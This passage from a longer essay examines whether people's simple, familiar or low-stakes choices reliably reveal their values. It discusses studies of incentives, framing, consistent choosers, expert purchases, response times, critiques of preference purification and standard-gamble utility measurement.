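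Paying people sometimes made their judgements less accurate. In another study, students predicted which of their fellow students had won honours, with the help of a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid students mostly followed the formula and were right 66% of the time. Paid students tried harder, but tended to abandon the formula for their own judgement and were right 63% of the time.

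These tasks have correct answers. For choices that express what people want, the review gives some reason to accept low stakes. When people stated how much they would pay for things, higher stakes halved the spread of their answers without changing the average. In that case, many low-stakes choices are as informative as a few high-stakes ones.

But low stakes can also let minor motives determine what people choose. In one kind of experiment, people bet repeatedly on which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on 60% of the time, they would win most by betting on red every time, but they often switch between the two. They switch less when they can win more. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that betting on red every time is boring, and that people give up some money for variety. That is a good reason to switch, but an observer who thought the bets were only about money would misread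 them.

Generosity also depends somewhat on the stakes. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019) combines results from many experiments using two games. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. Raising the stakes reduced giving by about 0.15 of a standard deviation, and by more when the difference in stakes was large. In the ultimatum game, the second person can reject the division, leaving both with nothing, and the stakes made almost no difference to offers. These offers partly reflect a fear of rejection, so the result suggests that low stakes don't remove strategic motives. With a smaller pot, the first person has less to lose, but the second also gives up less by rejecting a mean offer.

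### A month's income for the right answer

Few of those studies used very large sums. One that did was *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023), which tested 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student answered some unpaid questions, then two more for a possible bonus. For about half of them, chosen at random by session, the bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings, a normal payment for such an experiment. For the rest it was 13,000 shillings, or 108% of the median student's monthly income.

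The questions tested for four well-known biases. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people first think it costs 10. Students also had to estimate how likely a woman is to have cancer after a positive test, choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, and estimate how long light takes to reach Jupiter after considering an irrelevant number.

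The larger bonus made students spend 39% longer on their answers. The share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48% on questions like the one about the bat and ball, but performance on the other five tasks did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates were between 40% and 90%. Sixty-eight economists and students trained in the field had expected performance to improve by about a quarter.

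An extra minute of thought was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues suggest that people often lack the right way of looking at the problem, and that trying harder doesn't easily give them one. They add that the results cast doubt on explanations that treat bias as a rational way to save effort.

Other reviews differ about how general this is. Yechiam (2024), in *Behavioral economics enhancers*, finds a small but reliable benefit from incentives across several meta-analyses, about 0.2 standard deviations for errors that come from quick intuitive answers. The Nairobi students improved by about the same amount on the bat-and-ball questions, so the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Cala, Havranek and colleagues, in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from economics. After correcting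 for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found zero or tiny effects in field experiments.

If raising the stakes a hundredfold barely improves people's reasoning, lowering them by as much probably does little harm. This weakens the case against trusting low-stakes choices, but it doesn't strengthen the case for trusting them, because someone who misunderstands a problem will misunderstand it whatever the stakes. Also, none of the Nairobi questions were about what the students wanted, and a person can badly misjudge a cancer test and still know which sandwich she likes.

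### Performance under pressure

Large rewards can also make people perform worse. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009), in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, tested this in India and the United States. In the Indian experiment, 87 villagers played six games, such as repeating a sequence of coloured lights and steering a steel ball through a maze. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. Average spending in rural India at the time was 495 rupees per person per month. The groups playing for the two smaller prizes won 35% and 37% of the maximum possible, while the group playing for the largest won 20%.

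In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues gave 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) two tasks, with a top payment of $30 on one occasion and $300 on another. For the larger sum, the students did better at pressing two keys in alternation but worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to ten. In a third experiment, students in Chicago were paid 33 cents for each anagram they solved, whether they worked in private or in front of the others. They solved an average of 1.16 out of three in private and 0.67 with the others watching. So low stakes in money don't guarantee low pressure, and Anna may order a different lunch when her boss is at the table.

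The Nairobi students had a similar sum at stake and did not perform worse. One possible reason is that they had all the time they needed, whereas most of the tasks in India and at MIT allowed only a few minutes or a fixed number of tries.

Evidence from professional sport is mixed. *Do Professionals Choke Under Pressure?* (2005) reports that pressure harms professional footballers' penalty kicks. *Performance under pressure and its impact on compensation* (Dietl, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reviews many such studies. In one, National Basketball Association players were about one percentage point less likely to score a free throw in the last 30 seconds of a very tight game. In another, they were 5 to 10 points worse in the final seconds of very close games. Biathletes competing in their home country ski better but shoot worse, which resembles the difference between pressing keys and adding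 numbers. But handball players scored their penalties most reliably when it mattered most.

Dietl and his co-authors also analysed more than 7.5 million plays from 13 NBA seasons. The best-paid players did especially well in the closing minutes of close games, while the performance of lower-paid players didn't change much. But teams pay more for players who cope well with pressure, and those players then get more practice at it, so this doesn't show that high stakes make people perform better.

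In an experiment with monkeys, both low and very high stakes made performance worse. The monkeys had to make precise movements for rewards of different sizes. According to theScore's *Why do players choke under pressure?*, they were careless when the reward was small and often overshot the target. They were most accurate for a large reward and did far worse for a rare jackpot. Coleman (2024) reports the researchers' explanation that the brain's preparation for a movement peaks at a certain reward size and declines beyond it.

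If human choices follow the same curve, an observer should look for choices with moderate stakes, high enough to hold a person's attention but too low to frighten her. But all these studies measure skill at hitting a target. A footballer who misses a penalty still wanted to score, and anyone watching can tell. Pressure is a problem for the proposal only when it changes what people choose, as when a nervous house buyer accepts the first offer to get the purchase over with.

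### Small compared with what?

Whether people treat a sum of money as high stakes can depend on the other sums around it. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied *Golden Balls*, a television game show that ended with two contestants separately deciding whether to split a pot of money or try to steal it. The pots averaged more than $20,000. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over what the researchers call "big peanuts", sums that would matter to most people but looked tiny beside the others on the show. Similarly, someone might think hard about spending £300 on a coat but hardly notice an extra £300 in the price of a house.

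Where money comes from can also affect how much risk people take with it. *The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending* (2025), a meta-analysis of 36 studies, found that people take more risks with money after an unexpected gain, though the effect was low to moderate. Participants in experiments usually gamble with money the researchers have just given them, so anyone who relied on those gambles might overestimate the risks people would take with their wages.

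### Hypothetical choices

A choice with no consequences differs from one with small consequences. If a researcher asks Anna whether she would give up a year's salary to save a stranger's life, she loses nothing whichever way she answers. She does lose money when she pays 20p extra for free-range eggs, although the subject is much less important.

People often choose differently when the stakes are hypothetical. In a study that Camerer and Hogarth review, 31% of people said they would buy an everyday product such as a calculator or a box of chocolates, but 9% did when the offer was real. Camerer and Hogarth also found that moving from no payment to a small one changed behaviour more often than moving from a small payment to a large one. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, found that hypothetical stakes shifted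 the typical result in 26 of 36 studies. When people state what they would pay for public goods such as a cleaner environment, estimates of the average overstatement range from 35% to 200%.

Real and hypothetical choices can match on average, as they do in some recent studies, but Fitzgerald shows that they can still imply different values for individual features. For example, people might actually pay £4.00 for a plain sandwich and £4.50 for an organic one, but say that they would pay £3.25 and £5.25. The average is £4.25 both times, yet the hypothetical answers make the organic label look four times as valuable. A correct average is therefore not enough for an observer who wants to extend Anna's values to new cases, because the observer needs to know how much she cares about each feature.

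### Small choices that add up

A low-stakes choice can become a high-stakes one when it is repeated. Anna could bring her lunch from home for £2 less than she pays for a sandwich. This hardly matters on any one day, but over 230 working days it comes to £460. If she invested that every year for 40 years at 3% above inflation, she would have about £35,000.

Inattention is also harder to defend when a choice recurs. Comparing two tins of tomatoes once was not worthwhile, because it took 5p of effort for an expected gain of at most 4p. But if Anna buys a tin every week, a single comparison could gain her about £2 over a year. Her inattention is reasonable only if she considers each purchase on its own. Her mistakes may go in different directions, which lets an observer average them out when estimating her tastes, but her losses still add up because every mistake leaves her worse off.

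The effects of small dietary choices don't add up in a simple way. No single lunch does Anna measurable harm, so she can reasonably ignore her health each time she orders. An observer who judged each lunch separately would conclude that she doesn't care about her health, although she might be horrified by what 9,000 such lunches would do to her. Similarly, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that people's caution about small gambles would imply absurd caution about large ones.

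### Three marks, eight kinds of choice

"Simple", "familiar" and "low-stakes" don't always describe the same choices, though people often mention them together. In the table below, a choice is simple if it has few options and their results are easy to foresee, familiar if the person has made it many times, and low-stakes if getting it wrong once would do little harm.

An observer who trusts simple choices will learn from someone leaving a burning house and ignore a diner puzzling over a long foreign menu. One who trusts low-stakes choices will do the opposite. Requiring choices to be simple, familiar and low-stakes leaves only the first row, where people may hardly care what they get. Requiring just one of the three excludes only the last row, and so includes the farmer's harvest, which is about as hard and as serious as everyday decisions get.

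| Simple | Familiar | Low stakes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordering tea or coffee at the usual café |
| Yes | Yes | No | Waiting for a lorry to pass before crossing the road |
| Yes | No | Yes | Picking one of two new ice cream flavours |
| Yes | No | No | Leaving a burning house |
| No | Yes | Yes | Planning the week's meals |
| No | Yes | No | Deciding when to bring in the harvest, for an experienced farmer |
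| No | No | Yes | Choosing from a long menu in an unfamiliar cuisine |
| No | No | No | Choosing a pension fund for the first time |

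## Recognising trustworthy choices without already knowing the values

An observer who sorts choices into low-stakes and high-stakes is making assumptions about what people value. Choosing between a ham sandwich and a cheese one is low-stakes for one person but not for another whose religion forbids pork. This is part of a wider circularity. To know that a person chooses well in some domain, an observer has to know what she wants there, which is what the observer hoped to learn from her choices.

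### The circle

The proposal's first premise is that people's choices in the trusted domain have low regret by their own reward function, R. To check this for Anna's lunches, an observer would have to compare what she ate with what she wanted to eat, which requires knowing R. But the observer was going to infer R from those lunches, on the assumption that they had low regret. The third premise is that R is the same in hard cases, but checking her lunches against the values behind her pension decision doesn't help, because the observer knows even less about those. The proposal therefore depends on its second premise, that an observer can recognise trustworthy choices without knowing R.

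A detailed model of human error doesn't remove the circularity. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe how economists try to model the whole process that leads from preferences to choices, including biases, and then work backwards from choices to preferences. They warn that choices provide limited information about such a model, so economists have to keep its account of biases simple.

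Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a model can predict every choice without determining what people value. In Bernheim's example from economics, each option has two scores, s and u, and people take the option with the highest s among those whose u is above some threshold. One economist thinks that u measures how much people value an option and s how much it catches the eye, so people take the most eye-catching option that is good enough. Another thinks that s measures value and u measures how much an option catches the eye, so people take the best of the options they notice. The two economists predict the same choices but disagree about what would make people better off.

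To avoid this circularity, an observer needs a test that doesn't require knowing R, and a reason to believe that choices that pass it have low regret. That reason will be a normative assumption, but it may be easier to defend than assuming that people choose well whenever a choice is simple, familiar or low-stakes.

### Options that are better by almost any standard

Sometimes an observer can tell which option is better while knowing very little about the person choosing. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell the same product under different tariffs. They think it is safe to assume that customers would rather pay less for the same amount of energy. Yet customers often fail to choose the cheapest supplier when tariffs are complicated.

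Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes a similar case in health insurance. The economist Benjamin Handel studied a large American firm where one health plan had become worse than another no matter what happened to an employee's health, yet many employees stayed in it. Handel's model implies that employees would switch plans only for a benefit worth more than about $2,000 to them, which is hard to explain by the time and effort of switching alone.

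In such cases, an observer has to assume only that people prefer more money to less, other things being equal. The observer therefore learns almost nothing about what else a person values. An employee who leaves the worse plan may still misjudge her chance of falling ill when she compares two plans that each have advantages. Infante and colleagues point out that an apple and a chocolate bar have no such objective ranking.

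These cases can still help an observer screen out other choices. Someone who stays in an insurance plan that is worse in every respect than another on offer is probably not paying attention to her insurance, so the plans she picked in earlier years are also poor evidence of what she values. But this assumes that people who are careless in one choice tend to be careless in others.

### What people know about their options

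Bernheim suggests using factual questions to check whether a person understands her options. In one of his examples, Norma has just taken a physics test and would pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she has passed. She remembers passing 70% of her earlier science tests, but she passed 90%. Once she hears the true figure, she will pay up to $80. If the security had cost $70, she would have turned it down because of her poor memory and missed out on $10 of value. An observer can work out this loss without knowing her real chance of passing, or whether she would want the money more after a success or a failure.

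What people say after a choice can also help show whether it was a mistake, if they mention the facts they got wrong. Suppose Norma opens a box of pears and says that she would have been happier with apples. She may have made a mistake or changed her mind. If she says that she forgot the box held pears and would otherwise have taken the apples, the observer knows that she made a mistake and why.

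Checking people's beliefs can reverse a conclusion about policy. Rees-Jones describes a study by Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman of school choice in New Haven, Connecticut, where a child could lose a good place if the family ranked an unlikely school first. A family that ranked school B first might therefore have wanted school A but thought it had no chance there. The researchers surveyed the families and found that they often misjudged their chances. The existing system appeared to serve families better than the main alternative when the researchers assumed that families knew their chances, but the alternative was better once they took the mistaken beliefs into account.

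But people can know a fact and still not use it. In the United States, price labels usually leave out sales tax, which the shop adds at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that people bought less when labels included the tax, and they treated those purchases as the better guide to what people wanted. But their own survey showed that shoppers generally knew about the tax, so Bernheim objects that they hadn't shown that shoppers misunderstood the price. Shoppers may forget the tax while they are choosing, in which case the ordinary labels lead them to make mistakes. Or the new labels may remind them that they are giving money to the government, which they dislike. Testing whether shoppers know the tax rate wouldn't show which explanation is right.

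Knowledge tests also work only if people who understand their options choose well among them. A smoker may get full marks on a test of what cigarettes do to her lungs and still smoke against her own values.

### Choices that agree across frames

If a person would make the same choice whichever way a form presents it, the presentation can't be the reason for her choice. Goldin and Reck use this idea in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018), even when an observer sees each person choose only once. They imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If customers have to give permission, 40% let the company use their data, compared with 65% if it assumes permission unless they object.

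Suppose the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and the default only ever pushes people towards itself. Then, of every 100 customers, 40 would allow the use of their data under either policy, since 40 do so even when they have to act. Another 35 would refuse under either policy. The remaining 25 go along with the default. Goldin and Reck call people who would choose the same way under both policies consistent choosers. Here there are 75 of them, and 40 of the 75, or 53%, want to allow the use of their data. In general, if a is the share of people who pick an option when it is not the default, and b is the share who end up with it when it is, then

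share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = a / (a + 1 − b).

Goldin and Reck applied this formula to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Before the change, 49.1% of new employees joined the plan, and after it, 85.9% did. This means 63.2% of new employees were consistent choosers, of whom 77.7% preferred to be in the plan.

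Anna is not a consistent chooser, because she goes along with whichever rule her company adopts. To learn what people like her prefer, an observer has to extrapolate from consistent choosers. Without extrapolation, the share of all employees who prefer the plan could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%.

Goldin and Reck found that groups of employees with more consistent choosers, who make the same choice whatever the default, also tended to be keener on the retirement plan. Employees who follow the default are therefore probably less keen than the rest. If they have the same preferences as consistent choosers of the same age, sex, race and income, about 71% of them would rather be in the plan. If people follow the default only when they have little to gain or lose, the estimate falls to 56%. On either estimate, most employees who follow the default want to be in the plan, but we can't tell from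 this whether a particular employee does.

### Consistent mistakes

The calculation depends on what Goldin and Reck call the consistency principle, that people who choose the same way under every frame are choosing what they prefer. They acknowledge that this fails if a bias is present in all the frames. Suppose Anna chooses on payday between £100 now and £110 a month later, using a form that preselects one option. She takes the £100 whichever option is preselected, so she counts as a consistent chooser, but she may be taking it only because she can have it at once. Comparing this choice with the one she made months in advance would expose that bias, but would not expose a bias that affected both choices.

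To see why comparing more frames can't solve the problem, suppose that the amount a person will pay for something under frame f is

v + b + e_f,

where v is what it is worth by her own values, b is a bias that is the same in every frame, and e_f is the effect of the particular frame. The difference between her answers under frames f and g is e_f − e_g, which contains neither v nor b. If Anna would pay £70 for a coat under every frame, she may value it at £70, or she may value it at £50 and always overestimate by £20 how much she will wear it.

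Economists' usual tests of rationality have the same weakness. They check, for example, that someone who picks x when she could have had y doesn't pick y on another occasion when she could have had x. Bernheim points out that a person who chooses by running down a checklist can pass this test without having any coherent objectives. Someone who always chose what she liked least would pass too, so no test of consistency can rule out the reversed pair. An observer can use inconsistency as a reason to distrust some of a person's choices, but needs more than consistency to trust them.

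### What well-informed people buy

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same dose of the same active ingredient. Someone who buys Bayer may value something about the brand, or she may wrongly believe that it works better. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, tried to separate these explanations by looking at what experts buy. Shoppers on average chose a national brand of headache remedy over a shop's own brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists.

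Knowledge seems to explain much of this gap. The average respondent correctly answered 59% of questions about the active ingredients of well-known brands, while pharmacists answered 89% correctly. Shoppers who could name all the ingredients were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the shop's own brand than shoppers who could name none, even after the researchers adjusted for income and compared people who shopped at the same chain in the same period. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and believed own-brand products were just as safe, having a medical job made little difference to whether they bought the own brand.

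Bronnenberg and colleagues found that chefs bought the shop's own brand of staples such as salt and sugar 77% of the time, compared with 60% for other people. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. Even chefs pay more for national brands of many foods, so ordinary shoppers who do the same are probably not making a mistake.

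This method isn't circular because the researchers identify experts by their jobs and their answers to factual questions, as Rawls identified competent judges by their abilities rather than their verdicts. But the researchers have to assume that informed and uninformed shoppers would get the same benefit from the same product. They support this by showing that, for the product features they could measure, well-informed shoppers have similar tastes to other people. The assumption may still fail for features they couldn't measure, such as the comfort an anxious parent takes in a familiar packet. Bronnenberg and colleagues add that a branded painkiller may relieve pain better because the buyer believes in it, in which case telling her the truth could make her worse off.

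Experts are a less reliable guide to pensions. Financial advisers understand fees better than Anna does, and she might sensibly copy them when two funds hold the same shares. But how much they save depends on their own incomes, their health and how much they care about their old age, and their knowledge of finance doesn't show how much Anna should care about her own. If she and the advisers are both too impatient, comparing her savings with theirs won't reveal it.

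### Valuing the same thing twice

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, measure mistakes without using anyone else's preferences. They ask the same person to value an investment twice, once from a simple description and once from a complicated one. In Bernheim's example, the simple description promises $24 in 15 days, and the complicated one promises the proceeds of $10 invested for 15 days at 6% a day, compounded daily. Since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 24, the two investments are the same.

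Suppose Anna would pay up to $20 for the investment when it is described simply and up to $16 when the description is complicated. If she cares only about how much money she gets and when, at least one of these answers is wrong. The observer can see this without knowing how much $24 in 15 days is worth to her. To decide which answer to distrust, the observer can test her on compound interest. If she fails, she probably misunderstood the complicated description, whereas the simple one didn't require her to understand compound interest.

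The gap between the answers also measures how much she stands to lose. Let q be her valuation in the simple version and p her valuation in the complicated one, and suppose the price is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $24. She makes a mistake only if the price falls between p and q, which has a probability of |q − p|/24, and she then loses |q − p|/2 on average. So

expected loss = (q − p)² / 48.

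For Anna this is about 33 cents. If the gap were twice as large, the expected loss would be four times as large.

Ambuehl and colleagues used this measure to evaluate financial education. In an early version of the experiment, which Bernheim describes, a lesson on compound interest greatly improved people's understanding, and they reported using what they had learned. They also valued the complicated investments more highly, which could have been expected to help because people commonly underestimate compound growth. Yet their decisions were no better overall, because they had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson and raised their valuations indiscriminately. If one person undervalues an investment by $4 and another values it correctly, a lesson that makes both add $4 corrects the first person's mistake but makes the second overvalue the investment by $4.

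The published version compared a lesson that included practice and feedback with one that didn't. The two looked equally good by the usual measures, test scores and whether people's valuations moved in the right direction, but only the lesson with practice and feedback reduced the average size of people's errors.

According to *A method for evaluating the quality of financial decision making* (2018), a report on the same approach, the method requires no mathematical model of how people decide, and its results hold up even if people also have flaws that the study doesn't examine. For example, if Anna is too impatient, she will undervalue the investment under both descriptions, so her impatience won't create a gap between them. This helps anyone measuring how much harm a particular misunderstanding does, but it is a problem for someone who wants to learn R, because the $20 may also be wrong.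 The method therefore gives an observer better grounds for discarding the complicated choice than for trusting the simple one.

### Confidence and speed

Another approach is to ask people how sure they are of their choices. Anna is the person most likely to know what she wants, and she can tell an observer that she is unsure about a choice without saying what her values are. But she can't report a mistake she hasn't noticed. To show that less certain people make larger errors, Enke and colleagues also had to use problems with correct answers. An observer can't check whether this pattern holds for Anna's choice of lunch without knowing what she wants, so they have to assume that it does.

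How long people take to choose can also be informative, since they tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer use this to address a problem in learning from inconsistent choices. Suppose that whenever Anna compares x with y, she has an impression, d, of how much better x is. Her impression varies from day to day but on average equals the true difference. She chooses x if d is positive and y if it is negative, and she decides faster the further d is from zero.

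If d is +1 on 60% of days and −2 on the other 40%, she takes x more often. But its average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so she actually values y more. An observer who only counted her choices would get her preference wrong. One who also timed them would notice that she takes y quickly and x slowly. The general result follows from a standard way of writing an average:

R(x) − R(y) = ∫₀^∞ [P(d > z) − P(d < −z)] dz.

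Because stronger impressions lead to faster decisions, each value of z corresponds to a time limit. The first probability is the chance that she has taken x within that limit, and the second is the chance that she has taken y. If the first is higher at every time limit, the integral is positive and she values x more. In the example, the first is higher only at the longer limits, so an observer following this rule would not conclude that she prefers x.

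The proof improves on the noisily rational model by making no assumption about the shape of the random errors' distribution, but it does assume that the errors average out to zero. A constant bias towards x would raise d every day, and Anna would then choose x more often and more quickly. An office worker who is hungry at four o'clock may take a chocolate bar immediately. Habits, good or bad, can also make people fast. Response times are therefore better evidence of how strongly a person leans towards an option than of whether she is right to do so.

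### Is there an inner rational agent?

So far we have assumed that Anna has settled values, which her choices either express or distort. Infante and colleagues think economists are wrong to assume this. They criticise what they call preference purification, in which an economist treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly.

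In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. Such a large difference is hard to justify, but that doesn't show which price is right. In an experiment on office snacks, people who chose next week's snack in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy than people who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time. Hunger makes food easier to imagine and harder to ignore. Infante and colleagues deny that effects like these come from errors of reasoning. On their view, correcting the reasoning wouldn't reveal whether an apple or a chocolate bar was the better choice.

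Critics of preference purification argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain how the shell distorts choices, but they assume the agent inside is rational without giving a psychological account of it. If no such agent exists, there are no hidden preferences to recover.

Bernheim agrees that "true preferences" are probably a fiction. He thinks people weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights may depend on the context. But he still thinks choices can be a guide to welfare, because an adviser can draw conclusions even when some trustworthy choices conflict. If Anna's trustworthy choices imply that a mug is worth $3 to her in one context and $5 in another, the adviser can conclude that its value to her is between $3 and $5.

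Bernheim also distinguishes between direct judgements, about things a person wants for their own sake, and indirect judgements, about how to get them. He argues that economists have found evidence of error only in indirect judgements. Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, replies that direct judgements are rare. Friendship may be worth having for its own sake, but someone who picks an apple is almost always predicting that she will enjoy it, and she could be wrong. Bernheim's position allows for this, because he holds that people who know apples and pears well can predict how much they will enjoy each. Familiarity therefore matters in his proposal because it makes such predictions accurate.

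Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of the case against hidden preferences but defends Bernheim and Rangel's framework. She asks what it could mean to say that an inconsistent person has consistent preferences underneath. If these preferences are real states of mind, every inconsistent choice goes against the person's own better judgement, which is implausible. A person who pays extra for certainty in one gamble but not in another doesn't usually think she is giving in to weakness. If the hidden preferences are only those she would have under ideal conditions, they may not be hers in any useful sense. Someone who knew everything might have no wish to read, but that wouldn't show whether reading is good for her now.

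Thoma proposes starting from the ends a person already has and correcting only the person's reasoning about how to achieve them. The corrected choices may not all be consistent, but Bernheim and Rangel's framework doesn't require consistency.

The proposal can't accommodate inconsistency so easily, because a single reward function ranks every option. An observer persuaded by Thoma would have to keep several reward functions, one for each way of weighing considerations that Anna's trustworthy choices support, and give her firm advice only where they agree. Economists already do something similar with loss aversion, which some regard as a mistake and others as a preference worth respecting. Rees-Jones recommends calculating a policy's effects under each view, and under the views in between, so that readers can see whether the disagreement matters.

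### What an observer has to assume instead

Even when people choose the same way however a decision is framed, an observer has to know their values, R, to rule out a bias that all the framings share. An observer who relies on response times needs the same knowledge to rule out errors that don't average out, and one who relies on people's confidence needs it to rule out errors those people don't notice.

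An observer can tell whether someone has chosen well without already knowing their values when one option is better by almost any standard. This requires assuming only that people would rather pay less for the same thing. But knowing only that about someone isn't enough to advise them on how much to save. The choices of well-informed people reveal more, although relying on them means assuming that everyone else shares their values.

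Knowledge tests and paired descriptions require the assumption that people who understand their options choose near-rationally among them. This assumption is normative, and the possibility that Anna understands everything and reliably picks what she hates is ruled out only by assumption. But it is easier to defend than generally trusting simple, familiar or low-stakes choices, because an observer can check whether someone understands their options.

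Trusting informed choices would change which choices belong in the trusted domain. Bernheim imagines Norman, who knows little about personal finance and saves nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would make him save 10% of his income without teaching him anything. If he instead works through the decision with an adviser who explains the consequences but recommends nothing, he shows that he has understood and decides to save 8%. An observer should trust that decision, although it is complicated, unfamiliar and high-stakes. The observer should be wary of Anna's choice when she buys a sandwich without knowing what is in it.

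## Applying preferences measured in small choices to large ones

Decision analysts have applied preferences learned from simple choices to complicated decisions since the 1960s. Howard Raiffa taught the method to business students at Harvard, and in 1976 he and Ralph Keeney published a version for decisions with several conflicting aims. One of their examples was a plan for Mexico City's airports, which officials had to judge by cost, capacity, travel time, safety, noise and the number of people displaced. Because few people can weigh all of these at once, the analyst asks a client to choose between simple gambles, works out a reward function from the answers, and calculates which plan scores best.

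The calculation uses expected utility theory, in which a gamble is worth the average score, or utility, of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981) says that decision scientists presume this theory describes people's basic preferences and use it to work out what people should do in more complex problems. In doing so, they rely on the proposal's first and third premises.

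### The standard gamble

Health economists use a question called the standard gamble to measure how bad an illness is. In the version used by van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, a person imagines having arthritis for the rest of her life. She can accept this or take a gamble, with a probability p of good health for the same number of years and otherwise death within a week. The interviewer varies p until she finds the two equally attractive. If good health scores 1 and death scores 0, then

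R(arthritis) = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p.

Suppose Anna has a serious illness that leaves her in pain but able to work. She is indifferent at p = 0.80 for this illness and at p = 0.40 for a worse condition in which she couldn't work. Her doctors offer an operation with a 70% chance of full recovery, a 20% chance of leaving her in the worse condition and a 10% chance of killing her. The operation scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.78. Living with the illness scores 0.80, so the adviser recommends against the operation without Anna ever having to weigh all three outcomes together.

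Health economists also use average scores to compare treatments for whole populations. They multiply the years a patient lives by the score for her state of health to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years in a state that scores 0.8 count as eight QALYs.

### Different questions, different scores

An analyst can ask a client to compare a sure amount, S, with a gamble that pays a larger amount, G, with probability p and a smaller amount, L, otherwise. Hershey and colleagues point out that the analyst can fix any three of these numbers and ask what value of the fourth would make the client indifferent. According to expected utility theory, it makes no difference which one the analyst asks for.

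Whether researchers ask for a sure amount or a probability seems to make a large difference in practice. Hershey and his co-authors re-examined 28 reward functions for money that Peter Fishburn and Gary Kochenberger had analysed from earlier studies. Where researchers had asked people to name the sure amount, 13 of the 17 functions implied caution about outcomes above a target, and 16 implied a taste for risk below it. Where they had asked for the probability, the pattern mostly reversed, with 8 of the 11 functions implying a taste for risk above the target and 9 implying caution below it.

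Different people had answered the two kinds of question, so the contrast might have reflected differences between the people. Hershey and Schoemaker put both kinds of question to the same people in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, and asking for the probability still gave systematically higher scores. In *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker showed that answers also depend on the sums and probabilities in the gamble, whether it mixes gains with losses, whether people are taking on a risk or getting rid of one, and how the question is worded.

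These differences can change which treatments look worth paying for. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, cite a study in which the same state of health scored from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the method. Suppose a £60,000 treatment gives someone ten years of full health that she would otherwise spend in that state. It adds 5.2 QALYs if the state scores 0.48 and 2 QALYs if it scores 0.80, so each QALY costs about £11,500 in the first case and £30,000 in the second.

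Questions that sounded simpler gave less consistent results in a study by Bleichrodt and his co-authors. They gave 65 economics students five kinds of question about the same states of health. In three kinds, students compared a guaranteed outcome with a gamble, and the resulting scores conflicted. In the other two, they compared two gambles, which sounds harder, yet the scores agreed. The largest gap between any two of the five methods was 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the agreement between the two gamble comparisons depended on counting every year of life equally, and it disappeared when the researchers assumed that each extra year was worth less than the one before.

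### Correcting the simple answers

When a client's answers conflict, an analyst can discuss them with her and let her revise them. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed correcting the answers with a formula when this isn't possible. It used prospect theory to describe how people answer simple questions, and kept expected utility theory for working out what they should do.

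Suppose Anna treats her present illness as the starting point when she answers the standard gamble. Full health is then a gain of 1 − R, and death is a loss of R, where R is the score of her illness. According to prospect theory, she gives the gain a weight w⁺(p) instead of its true probability p. She gives the loss a weight w⁻(1 − p) and multiplies it by λ, which measures how much more she minds losses than she likes equal gains. She is indifferent when

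w⁺(p) · (1 − R) = λ · w⁻(1 − p) · R,

so that

R = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p)].

Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25. By their figures, an 80% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.61, and a 20% chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.26. Anna's answer of 0.80 therefore gives a score of 0.61 / (0.61 + 2.25 × 0.26), or about 0.51. The same calculation turns her answer of 0.40 for the worse condition into 0.24. The operation now scores 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.75, compared with 0.51 for living with her illness, so the adviser recommends it.

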